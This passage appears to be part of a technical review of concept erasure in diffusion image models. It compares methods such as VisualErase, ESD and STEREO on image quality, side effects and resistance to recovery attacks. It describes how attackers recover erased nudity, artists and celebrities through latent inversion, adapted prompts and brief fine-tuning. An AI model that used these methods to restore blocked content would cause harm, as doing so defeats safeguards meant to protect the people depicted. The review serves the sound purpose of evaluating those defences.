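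TINA+'s results for celebrities show that the probe responds to changes in the weights. Against ESD, it recovered Taylor Swift, Elon Musk and Adam Lambert in 96%, 98% and 94% of attempts. Against STEREO, the rates were 94%, 46% and 64%. If TINA+ could copy any picture from any network, the rates for Musk and Lambert should not have dropped so much.

Xiang and colleagues also found that recovered latents for four objects look alike as noise but produce clearly separate clusters of internal activations. They consider this consistent with the models retaining knowledge of the concepts. But each object's activations came from a different erased model, so the clusters may partly reflect differences between the models.

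### How likely are the recovered latents?

Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues, in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, asked whether recovered latents are plausible as initial noise. They tested nine erasure methods on up to six concepts, using captions to guide the inversion, so their test isn't text-free. For each latent, they computed the negative log-likelihood under the Gaussian distribution from which sampling normally starts. They then compared concept images with ordinary COCO photographs by dividing one distance from random noise by the other:

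d = distance(concept images, random noise) / distance(photographs, random noise)

A successful erasure should make d large, because the latents for concept images would then be much less likely than those for photographs. The highest d was 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD. Many methods scored about the same as the unedited model, and some scored below 1.

Even 2.49 may overstate the effect. Rusanovsky and colleagues illustrate this value with concept images about 2,700 units from random noise and photographs about 1,700 units from it. The ratio of these distances is 1.6, and 2.49 is close to the square of that ratio.

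These latents are about as likely as those of ordinary photographs, but neither kind resembles typical random noise. For nudity erased with EraseDiff, the average negative log-likelihood was about 24,400 for nude images, 24,900 for photographs and 23,300 for random noise. The standard deviation for random noise was 91, so the nude images' latents are around 12 standard deviations from the random-noise average. Someone who generates images from random noise would almost never start from such a latent.

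The likelihood test also checks less than it seems to, because a latent's likelihood under a standard Gaussian depends only on its length, the property that TINA+ checks. Shuffling the values in a latent would destroy the picture without changing the latent's likelihood.

In another control, Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a picture of a church into small patches, shuffled them and inverted the result on a model with "church" erased. The model reproduced the shuffled picture poorly, and the shuffled picture's latent was less likely than the intact church's. This is evidence that inversion cannot make the model copy every picture, but it is only one example, and shuffled patches are much harder to reconstruct than a natural picture of an unfamiliar object.

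They also found at least ten distinct latents for each of five pictures per concept, so blocking one latent is not enough to block a picture. But all ten reproduce the same picture, so they don't show that the model can draw the concept in a new scene. The search starts by finding different compressed versions of the picture, so some of the variety may come from the image decoder, which erasure leaves unchanged.

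Learned embeddings are a better test of new variations, since the model has to compose a new image around the concept. But Textual Inversion can also add subjects that weren't in the model's training data, so a successful embedding doesn't prove that the model retained the concept. This test also needs a comparison with a concept that the model never learned.

### Attacks designed before the defence

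Good results against existing attacks may not carry over to new ones. Under the new nudity rule, all six prompt and embedding attacks recovered nudity from SalUn in 0% of cases, but TINA+ recovered it in 47.5%. VisualErase was tested against the same six attacks and TINA+, all of which predate it.

TINA+ partly adapts to the erased model, because it computes each latent using the edited weights. But it only looks for a latent that reproduces a given picture under the empty prompt. VisualErase's training covers only source captions and the empty prompt, so an attacker who knew this might combine an inverted latent with a neutral prompt, such as "a painting". The attacker could also optimise the initial latent directly for the concept, which worked well against AEGIS.

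Xiang and colleagues also used TINA+ to compare several versions of VisualErase. For Van Gogh, training only the cross-attention key and value matrices left a recovery rate of 46%. Training only self-attention lowered the rate to 0%, but UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeded in 3 of 50 cases. They chose the version that trains all attention layers, which stopped both attacks.

They did the same for nudity. Training all attention layers left 8 recoveries in 118 cases, so they tried five other sets of weights and chose one that left none. They had the probe's results when they chose the final version, so the zeros don't come from an unseen test.

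All these VisualErase figures come from its developers. The work was done in September 2026, so other groups have had little time to check it. Results from outside tests of earlier methods are mixed, and they support DUO's original figures better than SafeGen's or ACE's.

### Can brief fine-tuning bring the concept back?

Anyone with the weights can also train the model further. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) did this with models from which ESD and UCE had erased concepts, and found that the concepts often returned with considerable visual fidelity after little training.

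One of their attacks uses DreamBooth, a personalisation method, to fine-tune the erased model on a few pictures of the concept, with a rare word as its name. The attack also trains the model on ordinary pictures from the same broader category to preserve general quality.

The other attack reverses ESD. It trains the prediction for the concept's name c towards

ε(z_t, c*) + γ [ε(z_t, c) − ε(z_t, ∅)]

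where c* is a broader term, such as "building" for "church". If the unedited model predicts 0.3 for "building", 0.8 for "church" and 0.2 for the empty prompt, the target at γ = 1 is 0.9.

The notation suggests that the unedited model supplies these predictions. The attack would make little sense otherwise, because if ESD has lowered the prediction for "church" to −0.4, the erased model's own target would be 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, which points away from churches. If the unedited model is the teacher, the attack shows how easily the erased model can relearn the concept, but not how much of it survived.

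DreamBooth can teach a model subjects it has never seen, so recovering a concept this way may similarly not show that the concept survived erasure. Liu and Zhang conclude that erasure leaves the underlying representations largely intact. A stronger test would compare how many training steps the erased model and a model that never learned the concept each need to produce it. The result would point to surviving knowledge only if the erased model needed clearly fewer steps.

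Their formal criterion is too strict to settle this. Under it, a concept has not been removed if a small change to the weights and prompt gives the concept any probability above zero. A model never trained on images of churches could fail this test after a little training on them.

Both erasure methods in this study are text-keyed. None of the seven attacks on VisualErase changes its weights, so its published results don't measure resistance to fine-tuning. There is little reason to assume it would resist, because VisualErase learns to predict the true noise plus a correction that leads to a counterpart without the concept. Ordinary fine-tuning on concept images directly reverses this by training the model to predict the true noise alone. Erasing Van Gogh's style took only 1,000 updates, so undoing it may also be quick.

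### Avoiding a concept or making it less likely

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues distinguish two ways erasure might work. In guidance-based avoidance, the model steers away from the concept when prompted for it but can still generate it from other inputs. In destruction-based removal, the prompt still steers the model towards the concept, but images of it have become unlikely, so the model produces something close to it instead.

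The comparison covered seven methods, ten objects and three artistic styles. Two of the methods directly target the concept's likelihood. Gradient ascent increases the denoising error on 500 images of the concept. The task-vector method first fine-tunes the model to produce the concept more readily, then moves the original weights 1.75 times as far in the opposite direction. If fine-tuning raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.52, the edited weight is 0.50 − 1.75 × 0.02 = 0.465.

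The table shows how often, in per cent, a classifier recognised the erased concept. In the completion test, the unedited model runs the first 10 of 50 steps and the erased model finishes, much as in the partial-diffusion audit. The last column shows how often the classifier recognised other concepts, where higher is better.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | Learned embeddings | Added noise | Completion | Other concepts |
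|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 52.2 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 11.0 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 1.1 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 27.7 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 13.0 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 30.7 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 21.9 | 62.1 | 75.0 |

Every method scores below 5% on ordinary prompts, but the methods differ widely on the other tests. Gradient ascent comes closest to destroying the concept, while UCE and ESD look more like avoidance. STEREO fits neither description neatly. It resists learned embeddings and added noise, but the concept returns in 21% of images when the erased model completes a picture. The rate is 3% after only 5 steps by the unedited model.

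Low recovery can also result from general damage to the model. The models edited with gradient ascent and STEREO produce recognisable images of other concepts only about half the time, so some failures to recover the erased concept may be due to this damage.

The added-noise probe avoids the copying problem because it needs no picture. It adds random noise to the latent after each step so that sampling can follow more paths. Lu and colleagues generate 24 images per prompt with different amounts of noise and keep the one with the highest CLIP similarity to the concept. Some of the probe's success may therefore come from picking the best of 24 attempts.

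Even without extra noise, the choice of sampler affects how often the erased concept reappears. With DDPM, a standard sampler that adds random noise at each step, the classifier recognised the concept in 13% of ESD-u's images and 20% of ESD-x's. Lu and colleagues say the usual deterministic sampler gives rates close to zero. A low recovery rate on ordinary prompts may therefore hold only for the sampler used in the test.

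The inpainting test is harder to interpret. The erased model fills a gap in the centre of an image of the concept, and a classifier then scores the whole picture. The classifier recognised the concept in 62% to 69% of the results, compared with 78% for the unedited model. But the gap covers only about 19% of the picture, so some of these detections may come from the part that was never covered. Scoring the pictures with the gap left blank would show how much that part contributes. A separate CLIP score for the filled region avoids this problem, and STEREO had the lowest.

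Lu and colleagues also tracked what replaces the concept as the edit gets stronger. Gradient ascent and task vectors tended to produce one consistent alternative, while ESD produced more varied images. This fits their distinction, but they note that avoidance can also produce a consistent replacement.

VisualErase doesn't fit fully into either category. It changes the unconditional prediction, so it does more than redirect prompts. But to turn a latent that shows nudity into a clothed picture, the denoiser has to respond differently to nudity than to other content. The same is true of SafeGen, which has to locate explicit regions before it can cover them with a mosaic. Both methods train the model not to produce the concept, which works only if the model can still detect it.

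Whether this counts as erasure depends on the definition. Rusanovsky and colleagues define forgetting by what a model can generate with reasonable likelihood, whether that ability comes from training examples or generalisation. Under that definition, a model could forget nudity while still recognising it. If erasure means removing all knowledge of a concept, even a recovery rate of zero wouldn't prove erasure.

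## What does the model lose?

Editing visual features to erase one concept can also affect other concepts that share those features, whereas a text-keyed edit can stay close to one name. For example, images of nudity and of swimmers both show bare skin and limbs, and Van Gogh's brushstrokes resemble those of other painters.

Training under the empty prompt adds another risk, because guidance uses the unconditional prediction to generate every picture. As with SafeGen, if training changes only that prediction, guidance magnifies the change, which can affect even unrelated pictures, such as one of a bus. In VisualErase's ablation, FID was worst when only the unconditional prediction had a training target.

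The difference between visual defences and text edits is small on the usual measures of image quality, although the reasons above are good ones for expecting visual defences to harm the model more.

### Image quality on everyday captions

Xiang and colleagues tested every model on the same 30,000 COCO captions, with the same random seeds and initial latents. Each cell gives FID, then the CLIP score multiplied by 100.

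| Model | Van Gogh | Taylor Swift | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 14.0 / 26.6 | 14.0 / 26.6 | 14.0 / 26.6 |
| ESD | 14.5 / 25.9 | 13.0 / 26.5 | 13.6 / 25.6 |
| MACE | 12.4 / 23.5 | – | 12.8 / 24.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 14.1 / 26.2 | – | 15.4 / 24.1 |
| SalUn | – | – | 31.1 / 23.7 |
| STEREO | 15.8 / 26.0 | 18.3 / 24.6 | 15.7 / 25.3 |
| VisualErase | 14.7 / 26.5 | 13.8 / 26.7 | 15.5 / 26.6 |

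VisualErase raises FID by 0.7 for Van Gogh and 1.5 for nudity, and its CLIP scores stay within 0.1 of the original model's. It beats STEREO on both measures for all three concepts, although their FIDs for nudity are nearly equal. ESD has a lower FID than VisualErase throughout but is far less resistant to attacks. SalUn stopped all six text-based attacks on nudity but more than doubled FID.

FID alone can mislead. After MACE erases Van Gogh, the model has a better FID than the unedited one, but its CLIP score is 3.1 points lower. This means its pictures look more like the reference photographs but match their captions less well.

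### Which weights to train

Xiang and colleagues repeated the Van Gogh experiment with the same loss but different sets of trainable weights. The recovery columns show success rates in per cent.

| Weights trained | Millions | UnlearnDiffAtk | TINA+ | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention keys and values | 19.2 | 2 | 46 | 21.1 |
| All cross-attention | 44.0 | 0 | 2 | 17.4 |
| All self-attention | 49.6 | 6 | 0 | 14.2 |
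| All attention (the chosen version) | 93.5 | 0 | 0 | 14.7 |
| All linear and convolutional layers | 859.3 | 0 | 0 | 14.4 |

The smallest edit does the most damage and gives the least protection against TINA+. A likely reason is that cross-attention keys and values are the same for every picture under the empty prompt, so training can't change them for Van Gogh's paintings without also changing them for buses and kitchens. Queries and self-attention's keys and values vary with the picture, so training them lets the model respond differently to different pictures. Xiang and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it would account for the order of the first three rows.

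With this loss, editing the visual layers harms the model less than editing the layers that take in text. Training all linear and convolutional layers works about as well as training all attention layers. Xiang and colleagues prefer the attention layers because they contain 89% fewer weights. Training fewer weights saves memory, but the finished model is the same size either way.

### Limiting the nudity edit to a tenth of the weights

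Nudity varies more than one artist's style, and training the attention layers left a TINA+ recovery rate of 6.8%. Training all 815 million linear and convolutional weights outside cross-attention lowered this to 0.8% but raised FID from 15.5 to 16.7. Xiang and colleagues therefore looked for the weights in this larger set that matter most. They gave each weight θ_i a score,

s_i = average of |∂L_DBR/∂θ_i|

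where L_DBR is VisualErase's redirection loss and the average runs over image pairs, timesteps and noise. Taking absolute values matters because gradients of +2 and −2 would otherwise cancel, even though the weight strongly affects the loss on both examples.

They computed the scores on the original model, in four passes over the 109 pairs, and trained only the top 10% of weights. The training code sets the gradients of all other weights to zero. It also resets those weights to their original values after each step, because the optimiser slightly shrinks weights even when their gradient is zero.

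| Share of weights trained | TINA+ success (%) | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.8 | 16.7 | 26.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 16.7 | 26.4 |
| 25% | 0.8 | 16.0 | 26.5 |
| 10% | 0 | 15.5 | 26.6 |

A rate of 0.8% is one picture out of 118, so the four versions resist the probe about equally well, and the mask's benefit is in image quality. When weights were scored on two separate halves of the data, about 91% of the selected weights were the same, which suggests that the choice doesn't depend much on particular pictures. However, choosing weights by gradient doesn't guarantee good quality, since SalUn, which the mask is based on, has the worst FID in the comparison.

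### Damage to nearby concepts

Average scores over everyday captions can hide damage to related concepts. If an edit lowered the CLIP score by 10 points on 1% of captions and changed nothing else, the average would fall by only 0.1 points.

Three benchmarks measure such losses. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, by Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), is the oldest and covers celebrities, styles, characters and unsafe content. For each erased concept, it picks the 100 dictionary words closest to it in CLIP's embedding space and checks whether the model can still draw them. *Erasing More Than Intended?*, by Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), tests related concepts, such as tigers after "cat" is erased, or Cézanne after Van Gogh is erased. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, by Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), tests everything outside the erased concept, using prompts such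 as "a small red wooden car". The table shows how often, in per cent, a judge recognises concepts that should survive.

| Model | Nearby words (Moon) | Similar objects (Amara) | Similar artists (Amara) | All other objects (Saha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 59 | 85 | 69 | 92 |
| UCE | 54 | 83 | 61 | 67 |
| ESD | 26 | 66 | 40 | 54 |
| MACE | 31 | 66 | 49 | 55 |
| Receler | 32 | 65 | 23 | – |
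| AdvUnlearn | – | 64 | 27 | 55 |

The model loses something under every method, and a lot under most. AdvUnlearn's FID for Van Gogh was only 0.1 above the original model's in the VisualErase comparison, but after it erased an artist, the judge recognised similar artists less than half as often as before. In Moon and colleagues' tests, MACE's FID after erasing celebrities was slightly better than the unedited model's (13.0 against 13.2), but recognition of nearby words halved.

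The benchmarks differ on how much damage erasure does. UCE lost 2 points on similar objects in one benchmark and 25 points on all other objects in another, although unrelated objects should be easier to preserve. Saha and colleagues' detailed prompts may explain part of the difference. UCE ranks first for preservation in all three benchmarks, but it also erases less. When the target was unsafe content, Moon and colleagues still detected it in 60% of UCE's images, compared with 65% before erasure.

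Erasing a concept can make the model worse at drawing things that look like it. Before Pikachu was erased, the model drew a banana in eight out of ten attempts. Afterwards, the ESD version succeeded in two attempts and the Receler version in one, while the MACE version drew bananas in the wrong colour. Ten images is a small sample, but the same models also did worse on lemons. All three methods use the concept's name during training, so erasing a concept through text can also damage visual features it shares with others.

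Erasure can also affect the rest of a prompt that names the target. Given the prompt "a wooden bench and a bird", models that had erased "bench" could produce a wooden bird. Saha and colleagues found attributes attached to the wrong object in 35% of the unedited model's images and in 52% to 61% after erasure. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) reports that other things named in Van Gogh prompts appeared 12.4% less after his style was erased, and links the drop to roses, flowers and trees.

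Even when the right object appears, it may look worse. Amara and colleagues found misaligned animal limbs, cropped objects and blurred detail. Eleven people compared pictures of concepts that weren't erased, made before and after erasure, and generally preferred the originals. *TILDE* (2026) describes the risk that methods which optimise a reward will produce only a few kinds of safe image. A CLIP score wouldn't reveal this, because each picture could still match its prompt.

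### Are image-based defences better or worse?

None of the three benchmarks includes VisualErase, DUO or SafeGen, so they can't show whether visual training damages neighbouring concepts more than text edits do. The little direct evidence is mixed. Co-Erasing harmed look-alike objects more than ESD did in Li, Xiong and colleagues' comparison. But DUO did better than UCE when Park and colleagues measured how much pictures of ketchup, tomato sauce and strawberry jam changed after each method erased violence. UCE's average distances from the original model's pictures ranged from 0.38 to 0.51, compared with the 0.18 and 0.28 already given for DUO on one of these foods.

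It is now practical to compare erasure methods on the same test. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) provides software that runs twelve methods through the same measurements, including a retention score on user-supplied prompts. The twelve don't include VisualErase, DUO or SafeGen, but the software accepts other models, and all three methods have been applied to Stable Diffusion 1.4.

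### Anatomy, look-alikes and harmless photographs

VisualErase has no training examples of nudity that should remain, such as an anatomical drawing, a photograph of a breast examination or a classical statue. After erasure, the model might add clothes to these images or blur them too. Testing on COCO can't detect this problem because COCO contains no nudity.

Erasing a concept may especially damage content that the model already draws poorly. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), the unedited model could draw an oboe or a bell cote (a small shelter for church bells) only about 60% of the time, and both were sensitive to the erasure of any other concept. The same could be true of medical images if the original model draws them badly.

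Developers could add medical pictures, such as images of breast examinations, to the retention set, but this might make other nudity easier to recover. When Amara and colleagues added concepts similar to the erased one, the erased concept gradually came back, and the risk grew with each addition.

VisualErase has to recognise Taylor Swift's features to replace her face, so it might also change the faces of people who resemble her. Xiang and colleagues could test this with the celebrity detector they already use by counting how many other celebrities it still recognises.

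The same problem could affect photo editing. Someone who looks like Swift might change the background of her own portrait and get back a different face. FID wouldn't necessarily detect this, because it compares whole sets of pictures, and the new faces could look natural. Researchers could test for it directly by inverting harmless photographs, regenerating them with the original and erased models, and comparing each result with its source.

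### Collecting the pictures and making the counterparts

Unlike text-keyed erasure, image-based erasure needs pictures of what developers want to remove. To protect a private person, they would need photographs of that person. To remove nudity, staff have to handle explicit images, and there is some material they can't lawfully collect at all. DUO avoids part of this burden by generating its own examples, though someone may still have to check them.

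Making counterparts also takes work, with six candidates for each picture of Taylor Swift. After a commercial service refused to replace her face, Xiang and colleagues asked it to draw four of the scenes from descriptions alone. The pictures looked good, but their poses, objects and viewpoints differed from the originals, so training on them would have mixed these changes with the removal of her face.

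### Computing time

Training to erase Van Gogh's style took 14.2 minutes for VisualErase and 30.0 for STEREO on one H100, excluding data preparation. Generating STEREO's training pictures took another 11.8 minutes, for a total of 41.8. Xiang and colleagues give no preparation time for VisualErase. To match STEREO's total, VisualErase would have to make its 1,000 counterparts in 27.6 minutes, or about 1.7 seconds each. Erasing nudity takes five times as many training updates as erasing a style, and Xiang and colleagues don't report how long it takes.

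Either method is fast compared with the slowest alternatives. On an older A6000 processor, Moon and colleagues measured 0.1 minutes for UCE, 106 minutes for ESD and about 500 hours for Selective Amnesia, including data preparation.

### Erasing many concepts

Xiang and colleagues erase one concept per model, so it is unknown how much data and training time VisualErase would take to erase many. The data needed would probably grow in proportion to the number of concepts. At 50 pairs each, 100 celebrities would require 5,000 source photographs and 30,000 candidate edits. If each celebrity took as long to erase as Van Gogh's style, 100 separate training runs would take about 24 hours.

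Damage to other content may be harder to control. Text edits for different names act on different embeddings, but every concept erased with VisualErase changes the same unconditional prediction. If ten edits each moved the prediction for an unrelated picture by 0.02 in the same direction, the total shift would be 0.2. If the directions were random, the total shift would typically be about 0.06.

The damage also depends on which concepts are erased together. Amara and colleagues scored pictures of related concepts on how free they were from visible flaws (higher is better). The average was 71.9 after erasing one concept, 78.3 after erasing it with its synonyms and 71.4 after erasing it with unrelated concepts. Timing may matter too. Saha and colleagues removed "couch" more completely by erasing variants such as "red couch" one at a time than all at once. They measured only how often the couch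 returned, so erasing variants one at a time could also do more damage to pictures of chairs and beds.
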